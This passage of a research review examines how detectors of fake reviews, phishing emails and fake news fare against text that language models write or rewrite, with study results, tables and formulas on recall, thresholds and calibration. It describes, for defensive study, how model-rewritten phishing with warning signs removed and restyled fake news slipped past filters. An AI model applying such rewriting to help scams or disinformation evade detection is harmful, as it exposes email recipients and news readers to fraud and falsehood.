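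The same confusion of terms appears in other work. Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024), in *MAiDE-up*, collected 10,000 real hotel reviews and 10,000 generated ones in ten languages, and found that language, location and sentiment affect how well detectors perform. They call the task deception detection, but all the fakes are machine-written and all the real reviews supposedly human, so a detector could succeed just by telling machine writing from human writing.

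### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested a detector trained on human-written fake reviews, unchanged, on machine-written ones. Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *I Slept Like a Baby*, had the data to do this. They asked ChatGPT for 400 positive reviews of Ott's 20 hotels and compared them with the 400 honest and 400 fake reviews by people. But they trained new classifiers for each comparison, using 13 traits estimated from the text, such as the writer's age, extraversion and empathy.

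Giorgi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's reviews were closer to the human fakes than to the honest reviews on 11 of the 13 traits. They also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT's hotel reviews were more emotional and less descriptive than human fakes, and thin description was already a sign of a fake in Ott's data. An old detector might therefore catch ChatGPT's reviews more readily than human fakes, at least when the prompt is as simple as theirs. This is only a guess, since the hotel classifier relied on particular words, not personality traits. Outside reviews, Pfründer and colleagues tested a classifier trained on people's true and invented personal stories. Most lies got past it after a language model, guided by the classifier's scores, reworded them.

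A fairly inexpensive experiment would settle the point for reviews. It could start from Soldner's phone owners, whose honest and fake reviews come from the same source. Researchers would train a detector on the human text and set its threshold to flag, say, 10% of the honest reviews. They would then run a matched rewriting test on reviews left out of the training data, with a language model rewording both the honest and the fake ones.

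| | Original wording | Rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake reviews** | Recall before | Recall after |
| **Honest reviews** | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |

If recall fell and the false positive rate stayed at 10%, rewriting would have hidden the deception. If both rates rose by the same amount, the detector would be reacting to machine style, and catching more fakes would not mean it had become better at detecting deception. If the two rates became equal, the signal would be gone. A study that measured only recall, the top row, could mistake the second result for an improvement.

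The collection's 650 fakes by owners are enough for this, since if recall fell from 40% to 30%, the standard error of the drop would be under three points. In a second round, the language model should write new fakes from the instructions given to the human fakers, because a fraudster is more likely to ask for a new review than to edit an old one. How quickly real fakers switch to language models is a separate question, to be studied with dated reviews from a site such as Trustpilot.

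Researchers could then repeat the exercise with the hotel classifier, Giorgi's ChatGPT reviews, and TripAdvisor reviews that a language model had rewritten. If the hotel classifier lost much more accuracy than the phone detector, the most likely reason would be that it had been recognising Mechanical Turk workers' writing rather than deception.

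## Whether language-model authorship is what defeats phishing filters

Phishing researchers have run the kind of test that is missing for fake reviews. Several groups had a language model rewrite phishing emails, then counted how many a filter still caught. Filters usually caught fewer, but the loss ranged from a few emails in a hundred to most of them. It depended more on how the model rewrote the emails and on the detector than on the fact that a model wrote them.

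### What a comparison of two collections leaves open

Comparing human-written phishing from one collection with machine-written phishing from another can mislead, because a new collection can lower a detector's accuracy whoever wrote the emails. In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) found that simple classifiers could identify which of six public collections an email came from with 97% to 98% accuracy. Phishing detectors trained on these collections relied partly on the same clues to an email's source, such as dates, headers and web domains. When they trained a word-count classifier on five of the collections and tested it on the sixth, its F1 was between 0.82 and 0.90.

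Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, pooled the same six collections and trained the same type of classifier. On emails held back from the pool, its F1 was 0.99 and its recall was 98.7%, but recall fell to 85.0% on 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails from a seventh collection. A small neural network's recall fell slightly less, from 98.8% to 89.0%. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan's classifier lost about as much as these drops of 10 to 14 points when tested on an unfamiliar collection of older email. The comparison is rough because F1 and recall are different measures, but it leaves little reason to attribute the drops to machine authorship.

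The same design can also produce the opposite result. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues trained detectors on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on 88 emails written by ChatGPT and Llama 3. In 29 of 30 set-ups, the detectors caught between 67% and 100% of the generated emails. They did worse on phishing from 2015 to 2024, presumably written mostly by people, where their best F1 was 84.4%, compared with 99.5% on the older mail. *AURA* (2026) reports a smaller decline, from an F1 of 0.98 on phishing from 2017 to 0.92 on phishing from 2025, which the paper links only to changing campaigns.

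Kulal's test does not establish that old detectors handle machine-written phishing well. All the honest emails in the training data came from Enron, an energy company whose internal mail from around 2000 became public. A detector could flag a modern email about a parcel or a password just because it looks nothing like Enron's mail, and the test on generated emails included no honest ones, so it could not have revealed this. Kulal and colleagues also chose the 88 generated emails by hand from about 300, discarding those that didn't make convincing phishing.

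A matched rewriting test avoids most of these problems because each message serves as its own control. Let n be the number of phishing emails, b the number that the detector caught in the original and missed after rewriting, and c the number that it missed at first and caught afterwards. Then

drop in recall = (b − c)/n,

with a standard error of about √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n. Emails that get the same result twice contribute nothing to the drop, however odd the collection they came from. The test still doesn't isolate authorship completely, since a model that rewrites an email changes whatever its instructions tell it to change.

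### Known phishing emails, rewritten

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, ran an early test of this kind on filters that people use. They took 600 phishing and 600 honest emails from the public Nazario archive, and another 400 of each from a collection of "Nigerian" fraud, the emails that promise a share of a large fortune. They sent the emails to Gmail accounts and noted which ones landed in the spam folder. They also tested Proofpoint (a commercial filter), SpamAssassin (a free one), and three simple classifiers trained on other emails from the same collections.

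GPT-4o then rewrote the subject and body of each phishing email and left the sender unchanged. In one version the prompt contained only an instruction, and in the other it also contained three worked examples. The table gives the share of phishing emails that each detector caught.

| Detector | Nazario, original | Nazario, instruction only | Nazario, with examples | Nigerian, original | Nigerian, with examples |
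|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Proofpoint | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% | 99.8% | 94.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 90.8% | 77.5% | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 86.3% | 69.7% | 97.0% | 84.0% |
| Support vector machine | 92.5% | 88.8% | 70.2% | 97.5% | 79.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 81.8% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's raw counts. They differ from its printed "recall" column, which treats honest emails as the positive class. For the most heavily rewritten Nazario emails, that column lists 83.0% for Gmail, but Gmail caught 483 of the 600, or 80.5%.

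Chance can't explain drops this large. Gmail missed only 11 of the original Nazario emails, so at most 11 could have gone from missed to caught after rewriting, and the standard error of its 17.7-point loss is under two points. Recall also fell for language models used as detectors. On the Nigerian emails, it went from 99.8% to 91.3% for GPT-4 and from 96.5% to 77.8% for Gemini.

Afane and colleagues tested deliberate evasion with a language model as the tool, so their result may not show the effect of language-model authorship itself. Their instructions asked the model for emails that would get past phishing detectors and told it to avoid several of the usual warning signs. A person given the same instructions might have done as well. Detectors could lose much less accuracy if fraudsters merely ask a model to correct their English.

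The original emails may also have scored high because email providers already had copies of them. Researchers have shared the Nazario collection for years, and a large provider could easily have seen those exact messages. If so, any thorough rewording would help them get through. Afane and colleagues had no human rewriters for comparison, and they didn't test whether recipients would still fall for the calmer versions. They expected the calm tone to make people less suspicious, which is plausible, but a less urgent scam may also catch fewer victims.

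The accuracy losses listed in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) come from Afane and colleagues, though they are often read as separate confirmation. The paper gives losses of 3.2 points for GPT-4, 5.3 for naive Bayes and 6.1 for logistic regression after simple rewriting. It cites Afane and colleagues for these figures in its review of earlier work, and its losses for rewriting with examples exactly match Afane's results on the Nigerian emails. Its own experiments didn't involve rewritten emails.

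The smaller drops in accuracy are also worse than they look. Half the emails in Afane's test were honest and left unaltered, so each point of recall lost lowers accuracy by only half a point. Naive Bayes lost 6.5 points of accuracy on the Nigerian emails, which corresponds to 13 points of recall, or 52 more scams delivered out of 400.

### Why one test finds 9% and another 74%

The most alarming figure in this literature comes from Josten and Weis (2024), *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*. SpamAssassin let through 73.7% of the spam that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, at a rewriting cost of 0.17 cents per email. But the paper also reports a rate of 9.4% for the same filter and model.

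The difference was in the headers, the technical lines that record an email's route and sender. Josten and Weis took about 2,400 spam emails from a public collection almost 20 years old and made two versions, one with nearly all the original headers and one with most of them removed. They kept only the emails that SpamAssassin still caught and had the model rewrite those to sound less aggressive and less like spam.

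| | Original headers | Most headers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spam sent before rewriting | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Caught before rewriting | 1,457 | 189 |
| Rewritten and sent again | 1,135 | 137 |
| Passed after rewriting | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |

SpamAssassin had already missed 91% of the stripped spam before a language model rewrote any of it. The 73.7% is a share of the few emails that remained. Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of the stripped spam eventually got through, but the model never rewrote 1,902 of those 2,003 emails.

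Like other detectors, SpamAssassin flags an email if its score reaches a threshold, T. Suppose that the headers contribute h points and the wording w points, and that rewriting removes r points from the wording. An email that the filter used to catch then escapes if

h + w − r < T,

or, put differently, if r is greater than the margin h + w − T by which the email was over the line. Say the threshold is 5, and an email has 4 points from its headers and 6 from its wording. Rewriting that removes 3 points leaves it at 7, and the filter still catches it. Without the headers it starts at 6, drops to 3, and gets through.

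This explains much of the disagreement between studies. A strict threshold leaves wide margins but causes more false alarms. A detector that reads only the words has no other evidence (h) to use, and in Afane's test the three simple classifiers lost somewhat more accuracy than the three filters. Heavier rewriting makes r larger. When Josten and Weis replaced individual spam-like words from a list of more than 750, at most 0.4% of the emails escaped. A filter that adds up evidence from a whole message can evidently still work after a few words change. Far more emails got through when the language model rewrote whole sentences.

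The model's rewritten emails averaged about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning to the original, so some may have lost part of their sales pitch. Josten and Weis preserved the links but, like Afane and colleagues, did not test the emails on recipients. Josten and Weis acknowledge that the age of the spam and the choice of filter may explain some of the result. They also did not run legitimate mail through the filter, so the study gives no false positive rate.

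Thresholds matter even more in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, for which Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025) had GPT-4o write 63 phishing emails and sent them to accounts at three large providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%, according to Teesside University's summary of the study. But Yahoo also flagged 58% to 66% of the legitimate emails that GPT-4o had written, while Outlook flagged none. Yahoo's recall therefore exceeds its false positive rate by 24 to 32 points, and Outlook's by four. Yahoo did separate the two kinds of email better, but much of the gap between 90% and 4% reflects how readily each provider flags any email.

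Gmail caught about 14% of Opara's machine-written phishing emails but 80% of Afane's most heavily rewritten ones. Afane's emails were variations on old and possibly familiar scams, while Opara's were new. The sending accounts may also have mattered, because email providers judge senders as well as text. Opara's test included no human-written phishing sent from the same accounts, so the 14% catch rate is weak evidence about the effect of machine authorship. Gmail might have let through most human-written phishing as well.

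### Ten detectors under one roof

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence available because it puts ten detectors through the same tests and parts of it hold almost everything constant. Five detectors came from academic papers and five were practical tools, including the spam filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd. Chen and colleagues ran each one as released, with no further training, so these were fixed detectors in the strict sense.

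The nine detectors that did worse on machine-written collections declined by very different amounts. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written email, fell from an MCC of 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31, but Rspamd only slipped from 0.21 to 0.19. Two of the nine, the academic detectors T5-Phishing and PiMRef, had little accuracy to lose because they scored only 0.08 on human-written email, which is close to guessing. Phishing Email Agent, one of the practical tools, improved from 0.22 to 0.27.

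As Chen and colleagues warn, these differences between collections don't isolate authorship. Their two controlled comparisons are more informative.

#### The same messages, rewritten three ways

In one comparison, researchers put 1,600 phishing messages through three rewriting procedures. The first mostly replaced words with synonyms, the second followed fixed rules, and the third, based on Afane's work, let the model rewrite fairly freely as long as names and similar details stayed consistent. The detectors' results differed significantly among the three procedures.

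ScamLLM, an academic detector, had an MCC of 0.57 on the synonym version and 0.01 on the free version, so it went from fairly useful to useless on messages with the same origins and purpose. SecureNet also fell, from 0.74 to 0.46, but SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42, so neither version was harder for every detector.

A language model helped write all three versions, so machine authorship can't explain why a detector does well on one and badly on another. SecureNet scored 0.74 on the synonym version, not far below its 0.78 on human-written collections. Those scores come from different emails, so they are only weak evidence, but they suggest that a light rewrite by a model can leave a good detector's performance almost unchanged. The comparison doesn't include scores for the 1,600 original messages, which would have shown how much each procedure reduced recall.

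#### The same prompts, different models

In the other comparison, Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and the workflow fixed and changed only the generator. The table shows the MCC of six of the ten detectors.

| Detector | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
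| ScamLLM | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Rspamd | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

SecureNet's score on Llama's emails is more than three times its score on Claude's. PhishingV3, the best of the practical tools, performs about equally well on emails from GPT-5.4, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Ministral, but fails on DeepSeek's. Someone who had tested it only on the first five would reasonably have expected it to handle DeepSeek's as well. Rspamd's zeros probably mean it gave every email in those sets the same label.

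DeepSeek's emails also produced the most striking contrast in the benchmark: SecureNet caught 7.4% of them, and XGBoost, a classifier based on features of writing style, caught 87.8%. It would be natural to conclude that XGBoost is robust to this generator and SecureNet isn't. Yet both have an MCC of 0.20. With equal numbers of phishing and honest emails, recall R and false positive rate F are related to MCC by

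MCC = (R − F)/√[(R + F)(2 − R − F)].

If the test set was balanced in this way, SecureNet's figures imply that it flagged almost no legitimate emails, but it also flagged far too few phishing emails. XGBoost's figures imply that it caught most of the phishing by flagging most emails of both kinds, including about 72% of the legitimate ones. That false-positive rate would make it unusable as a filter for a company's incoming mail.

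Lowering SecureNet's threshold might recover some of the lost recall, if the phishing emails still score higher than the honest ones but now fall below the threshold. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan saw recall fall when the threshold rose. They tested detectors trained mostly on phishing on mail that contained less of it. Recall stayed high while the threshold was fixed, but dropped sharply once a limit on the number of alerts forced the threshold up.

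#### What the missed emails lacked

Chen and colleagues also found that, with the free rewriting procedure, the phishing emails that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed contained fewer explicit signs of what the sender wanted. Mentions of logins or accounts were about 36 to 38 percentage points less common than in the phishing they caught, requests to submit information were 32 to 39 points less common, and openly urgent phrases were about 15 points less common. The difference for direct instructions to visit a page was not significant.

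The emails that SecureNet missed contained fewer urgent words, yet they scored higher for scarcity, the suggestion that time or supply is short, on an automated measure of persuasion. The model could apparently imply a deadline without using the vocabulary that the detector had learned. Optimists about detection are right that a scam still has to ask for something, but the request can be worded differently from the scams in the training data.

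A similar pattern appeared where the two detectors disagreed. Chen and colleagues took the phishing emails that SecureNet caught and compared those PhishingV3 missed with those it also caught. For each of the five generators they could analyse, the missed emails had fewer urgent phrases, account references and requests for information. A conversational tone made no significant difference. At least for PhishingV3, this is evidence against the common idea that AI phishing gets past filters because its prose is fluent and friendly.

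Generators differ in how often they include these cues, which may be why detection depends so much on the generator. Given the same prompts, GPT-5.4 included a direct instruction to visit a link or page in 37% of its phishing emails, and Gemini in 84%. Requests to click or open something appeared in 23% to 60% of emails, depending on the model. The cues are only correlated with detection, and a missing account reference may coincide with other changes that the detectors respond to. Removing one type of cue at a time from the same emails would show which ones affect detection.

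Some of the lost accuracy comes from changes in honest email. In human-written text, phishing scored higher than honest mail on every combination of persuasive techniques that Chen and colleagues measured. In machine-written text, phishing scored clearly higher on only two of the 21 combinations, and honest mail scored higher on 12. The models made phishing more persuasive, but for most combinations they raised the scores of honest mail even more. Friendliness is the clearest example, with the typical score rising by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in honest mail. A detector trained to treat friendliness as a sign of phishing would therefore flag more honest mail.

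## Why disinformation detectors err in both directions

Language models have changed honest news as well as fake news, just as they have changed both honest email and phishing. This matters more for news because researchers have often trained fake-news detectors on data in which every machine-written article was false. A detector trained this way can learn to treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood. It will then catch nearly all generated fakes, miss many fakes that people wrote, and flag true stories that a journalist edited with AI.

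### Learning authorship in place of falsehood

Suppose a detector learns from 1,000 fake articles, 800 of them machine-written, and 1,000 honest articles, 10 of them machine-written. Machine style is then 80 times as common among the fakes as among the honest articles, while human style is about a fifth as common (20% versus 99%).

The detector also learns from content. Suppose the content of a typical fake is four times as common among fakes as among honest articles, and the content of a typical honest article is a tenth as common among fakes as among honest articles. If style and content are independent within each class, the detector can multiply an article's style ratio by its content ratio and flag the article if the product is above 1.

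| | A person wrote it | A language model wrote or edited it |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, passed | 80 × 0.1 = 8, wrongly flagged |
| **Fake** | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, missed | 80 × 4 = 320, caught |

Honest human articles and generated fakes make up 1,790 of the 2,000 training articles, so the detector would score about 90% accuracy in a test on similar data. On a website with equal numbers of all four kinds, its accuracy would be 50%.

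No single threshold sorts all four articles correctly. The honest AI-edited article scores 8 and the human-written fake 0.8, so any threshold low enough to catch that fake also flags the honest article. But within each column the fake scores higher than the honest article, so separate thresholds of 0.1 for human text and 100 for machine text would work if the website could tell which kind of text each article was.

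Different training data would also fix these errors. If half the honest articles in the training data had been machine-written, the ratio would be 1.6 for machine style and 0.4 for human style. The honest AI-edited article would then score 0.16 and the human-written fake 1.6, so the detector would classify both correctly.

### Early work on generated news

The problem is older than ChatGPT. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model that could write a whole news article from a headline, a date and the name of an outlet. Online workers rated propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it (2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the originals).

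Zellers and colleagues then trained detectors on 5,000 of Grover's articles and a similar number of real ones. The best existing model reached 73% accuracy, and a version of Grover adapted for detection reached 92%. They argued that developers should release strong generators because the best generator was also the best detector.

The labels in this test were "human" and "machine", so the 92% measures authorship detection. Part of the signal came from how Grover sampled its words. It drew each word only from the most probable candidates, never from the unlikely remainder. If those candidates together hold a share p of the probability, a person's article of n words would contain no unlikely words with a probability of roughly pⁿ. For p = 0.96 and n = 200, that is about 1 in 3,500. The absence of unlikely words is therefore good evidence that a machine wrote an article, but it doesn't show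 whether the article is false, because a true article written by Grover would lack them too.

Zellers and colleagues saw some of the danger of flagging real news. They noted that some websites already used software to write truthful news from templates, and they wanted people to check the detector's decisions.

Schuster and colleagues argued that people's style may change when they lie, but a language model's style stays much the same whether its text is true or false. Style can therefore help identify a text's source, but it is a poor guide to whether machine-written text is true. A detector that uses only style has almost no evidence for telling a false article from an accurate one when they differ only by the word "not", as in the New York Times reports that Schuster's team altered.

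### When every generated article in training is fake

Su and colleagues measured this shortcut in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They trained ten neural networks on true and false celebrity news stories written by people, and on 4,084 false stories that ChatGPT wrote from the titles and summaries of the human-written fakes. The training data contained no true stories by ChatGPT.

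One of the networks, RoBERTa-large, caught 99.9% of the fake stories written by ChatGPT and 78.0% of those written by people. It also wrongly flagged 19% of true stories written by people and 76% of true stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The ten networks flagged between 42% and 76% of these paraphrases. Raters found the paraphrases about as authentic as the originals, scoring them 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.6.

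When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true stories to the training data, the networks wrongly flagged only 5% to 11% of such stories, and recall on human-written fakes rose by 6 to 13 points. Both errors shrank, as in the invented example, because machine style was no longer much of a clue to whether a story was true. The before-and-after comparison leaves out true stories by people and fakes by ChatGPT, so it would not show any loss of accuracy on those. Results were less consistent on a small collection of political news with 97 human-written fakes, where one network's recall on the fakes fell by 3 points and another's rose by 32.

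Removing misleading measurements worked less well than adding honest machine text. Su and colleagues trained a simple classifier on measurements such as punctuation, parts of speech and emotional words, then dropped those that differed between human and machine fakes. The classifier caught 54% of human fakes, up from 47%, but it accepted only 72% of true human stories, down from 77%, and its overall accuracy fell. Some of the dropped measurements had evidently helped separate true stories from false ones, as well as human writing from machine writing.

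#### Changing the mix in three stages

The follow-up by Su, Cardie and Nakov, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, varied the training data more systematically, across three stages. People wrote all the true news in the stage representing the past. ChatGPT paraphrased half of it for the present stage and all of it for an imagined future. Within each stage, the researchers raised the machine-written share of the fake news from zero to 100%. The table shows how often RoBERTa-large labelled each kind of celebrity story correctly.

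| True news in training | Fakes in training | True, by people | True, by ChatGPT | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| All human | One-third machine | 77.3% | 21.5% | 80.4% | 99.6% |
| All human | All machine | 97.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| Half machine | All human | 75.9% | 97.2% | 79.9% | 20.4% |
| Half machine | Half machine | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |
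| All machine | All human | 29.0% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 4.4% |
| All machine | All machine | 85.4% | 85.7% | 43.7% | 99.5% |

A modest number of machine-generated fakes in the training data caused most of the increase in false alarms on honest AI-assisted news. When the true training stories were human-written, raising the machine-generated share of the fakes from zero to a third increased false alarms on ChatGPT's true stories from 20% to 78%. Recall on machine-generated fakes rose from 85% to nearly 100%, so someone who checked only that measure would have seen an improvement.

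A detector can also learn the opposite shortcut. When the network trained only on true news paraphrased by ChatGPT and fakes written by people, it treated human writing as the sign of falsehood. It flagged 71% of true stories by people and missed almost all of ChatGPT's fakes. A publisher could produce the same fault by editing all its copy with AI and training a detector on that copy and an old archive of fakes.

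The top row is the most relevant to a fixed detector, because that network was trained without any machine-written news. It caught more of ChatGPT's fakes than of people's, with only a small rise in false positives. Across all ten networks with this training, average recall was 6.4 points higher on ChatGPT's fakes, and the average false positive rate was practically the same for ChatGPT's true stories as for people's. Two of the ten, BERT-large and ALBERT-base, caught fewer of ChatGPT's fakes than of people's, by four and ten points respectively.

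This is evidence that old detectors don't fail as soon as a language model writes the news. In this test, the large errors appeared after researchers had updated the detector with one-sided data. But ChatGPT wrote the fakes from the titles and summaries of existing fakes, without instructions to avoid detection. A single generator from 2023 also can't represent every later one.

Accuracy fell much more when the subject changed. Su and colleagues also tested the network from the top row on political news, where it recognised only 31% of human-written true stories, compared with 84% for celebrity news. The true political stories were also roughly ten times as long as the false ones, which may have contributed. Anyone who had tested the network on old celebrity news and new machine-written political news could easily have attributed that loss to the language model.

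### Articles in another publisher's style

Detectors can also use a news outlet's style as a shortcut, since reliable outlets tend to sound sober and unreliable ones sensational. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) reversed this pattern in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* by having GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They then tested 13 detectors on the rewritten articles.

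LLaMA 2, a language model used as a detector without training for the task, lost 38 points of F1 on one collection, falling from 71.0 to 32.6. This is the most-quoted result, but it is quoted as a 38% drop. Detectors trained for the task lost between 3 and 32 points, depending mostly on the collection.

The test is also harsher than a real disguise would be, because a propagandist can restyle fake stories but can't make honest newspapers imitate tabloids. On the LUN collection of reliable and unreliable news, a trained RoBERTa detector scored 52.5 against CNN-style fakes and *Enquirer*-style true stories. When Wu and colleagues tried other publishers, replacing CNN with the *New York Times* raised the score by about one point, while replacing the *Enquirer* with *The Sun*, a British tabloid, raised it by 16. More than half of RoBERTa's 30-point loss therefore depended on which tabloid the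 honest articles imitated.

#### Training a detector to ignore style

To reduce the damage, Wu and colleagues built a detector called SheepDog. For each training article, GPT-3.5 wrote a sober version and a sensational one. If p is the detector's prediction for the original, and p_R and p_F are its predictions for the sober and sensational versions, training minimised the sum

L = L_news + ½[KL(p_R, p) + KL(p_F, p)] + L_attr.

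L_news penalises wrong predictions about the original article. KL measures how far two predictions differ, so the middle term penalises the detector when its prediction changes but only the article's style has changed. L_attr trains the detector to also predict why an article is fake, for example because it lacks credible sources. GPT-3.5 supplies the reasons for the training articles.

The table compares SheepDog with the ordinary RoBERTa detector on the CNN and *Enquirer* version of the test. The scores are F1, averaged over the true and fake classes.

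| Collection | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN (reliable and unreliable outlets) | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

On PolitiFact, SheepDog recovered about five of the 11 points that RoBERTa had lost. On the other two collections, SheepDog scored higher on restyled articles than RoBERTa did on the originals. Restyling still lowered SheepDog's score by about seven points on PolitiFact and LUN.

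Nearly all the gain came from the rewritten training articles. Without them, SheepDog scored 53.3 on the restyled LUN articles, barely better than RoBERTa, whereas removing the reasons lowered its score by less than a point. The score on LUN also varied with the choice of rewrites, from about 86 when every sensational version used the prompt "sensational" to about 77 when they used "emotionally triggering". A detector trained this way may therefore work well on styles its designers anticipated and less well on others.

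GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the restyled test articles, which could have made the defence look better than it was. Wu and colleagues partly addressed this by using LLaMA 2 for the training rewrites instead. The defence then scored 81.9 on LUN, still far above RoBERTa's 52.5.

#### Models without training for the task

In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) were more realistic in one respect, because they rewrote only false stories. They asked GPT-4 to judge political fakes without any training examples. It caught 48.6% of the human-written versions, 41.7% after ChatGPT had paraphrased them, and 34.8% after ChatGPT had rewritten them in a "serious, calm and informative" style to make them more convincing. On celebrity fakes, it caught only about 4% to 5% of both the human-written and ChatGPT versions, so rewriting could hardly lower its recall.

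This seems to contradict the results for Su's top-row networks, which mostly caught more fakes when ChatGPT wrote them. The prompts probably explain some of the difference. Chen and Shu asked for a calm, convincing rewrite, while Su's prompt asked ChatGPT to fabricate a story from a fake headline. Chen and Shu's data also contained no honest articles, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 became worse at judging truth or just less inclined to flag anything in a calm tone, which would also have reduced false alarms.

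Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, ran Wu's restyled articles through three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. None had training for the task. They measured accuracy and also calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To do this, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

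ECE = Σ (nᵢ/n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where n is the total number of answers and nᵢ is the number in group i. A model that is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence has an error of zero.

On the original LUN articles, Llama 3 was 87% accurate and its calibration error was only 1.6 percentage points. On four restyled versions of the test, its accuracy averaged about 49% and its calibration error rose by an average of 32 points. The other two models and two collections showed the same pattern. A newsroom that sent only the model's uncertain answers to a human editor would therefore miss many of the new mistakes.

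Singh and colleagues also tried giving true and false articles the same tone. Sober rewrites changed the calibration error by between −3 and +10 points, and slightly improved accuracy on celebrity news. Sensational or emotional rewrites added 22 to 40 points to the error and reduced accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. This fits the effect of swapping tabloids in Wu's test. Sensational wording in true stories seems to be a bigger problem for these detectors than sober wording in false ones. If so, an attacker who only rewrites false stories in a sober tone may do less harm than the restyling scores suggest.

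The study is recent, but it reuses rewrites by GPT-3.5, and its detectors are small models from earlier generations. Current models may write less uniform sensational prose, or classify it more accurately. Singh and colleagues add that sensational rewrites may simply be unfamiliar text that would reduce the models' accuracy on any task. They propose testing this by having the same models identify the topic of the rewritten articles.

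### What a new threshold could repair

Setting a new threshold takes some labelled recent articles and a few minutes of computing. A new threshold is enough if the scores have all only moved up or down and fakes still tend to score higher than honest articles. If honest articles now tend to score higher than fakes, the detector needs new training or other evidence.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen honest article. In their study of bias, Su and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for RoBERTa-large on celebrity news. That figure excludes true stories paraphrased by ChatGPT, the group the model most often misclassified, so it doesn't show whether a new threshold would reduce those errors.

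The follow-up gives a clearer answer for the most one-sided training data, with true news all by people and fakes all by ChatGPT. RoBERTa-large flagged 80.2% of ChatGPT's true stories and missed 87.9% of the human-written fakes. Take one of each at random. The probability that the true story is above the threshold and the fake below it is

0.802 × 0.879 = 0.70.

The detector therefore rates the true story as more likely to be fake than the fake one at least 70% of the time, and no single threshold can correct that. When the data are less extreme, the published error rates aren't enough to tell whether a different threshold would help, because they describe only one threshold.

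Among articles with the same kind of author, the same network still flagged fakes more often than true stories. It flagged 99.8% of ChatGPT's fakes and 80.2% of its true stories, compared with 12.1% of human-written fakes and 2.4% of human-written true stories. Separate thresholds for human and machine text might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy. But a website would need a reliable authorship detector to apply them, and an article that a journalist wrote and a chatbot edited doesn't clearly belong to either group.

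Grover's results are only weak early evidence that a detector can still rank texts correctly after its threshold has become unreliable. The largest Grover detector was 91.6% accurate when it judged articles one at a time, but 98.8% accurate when it had to say which of two matched articles was machine-written. Zellers and colleagues took the gap as a sign that detectors had trouble calibrating their scores, but comparing two articles is easier even when the threshold is perfect. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart, the best possible threshold gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2), and comparing pairs gives Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With that threshold, 91.6% accuracy on single articles implies 97.4% on pairs, which leaves little of the gap for poor calibration to explain. The test also measured whether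 detectors could identify machine-written articles, not whether they could identify deceptive ones.

Restyling can damage the ranking because it moves the scores of true and false articles in opposite directions. Suppose fakes originally score *d* points higher than true articles on average. If a new writing style adds *c* points to every article, raising the threshold by *c* fully restores the detector's accuracy. But if sober wording lowers the fakes' scores by *a* and sensational wording raises the true articles' scores by *b*, the difference shrinks to *d* − (*a* + *b*). Once *a* + *b* exceeds *d*, the true articles score higher on average.

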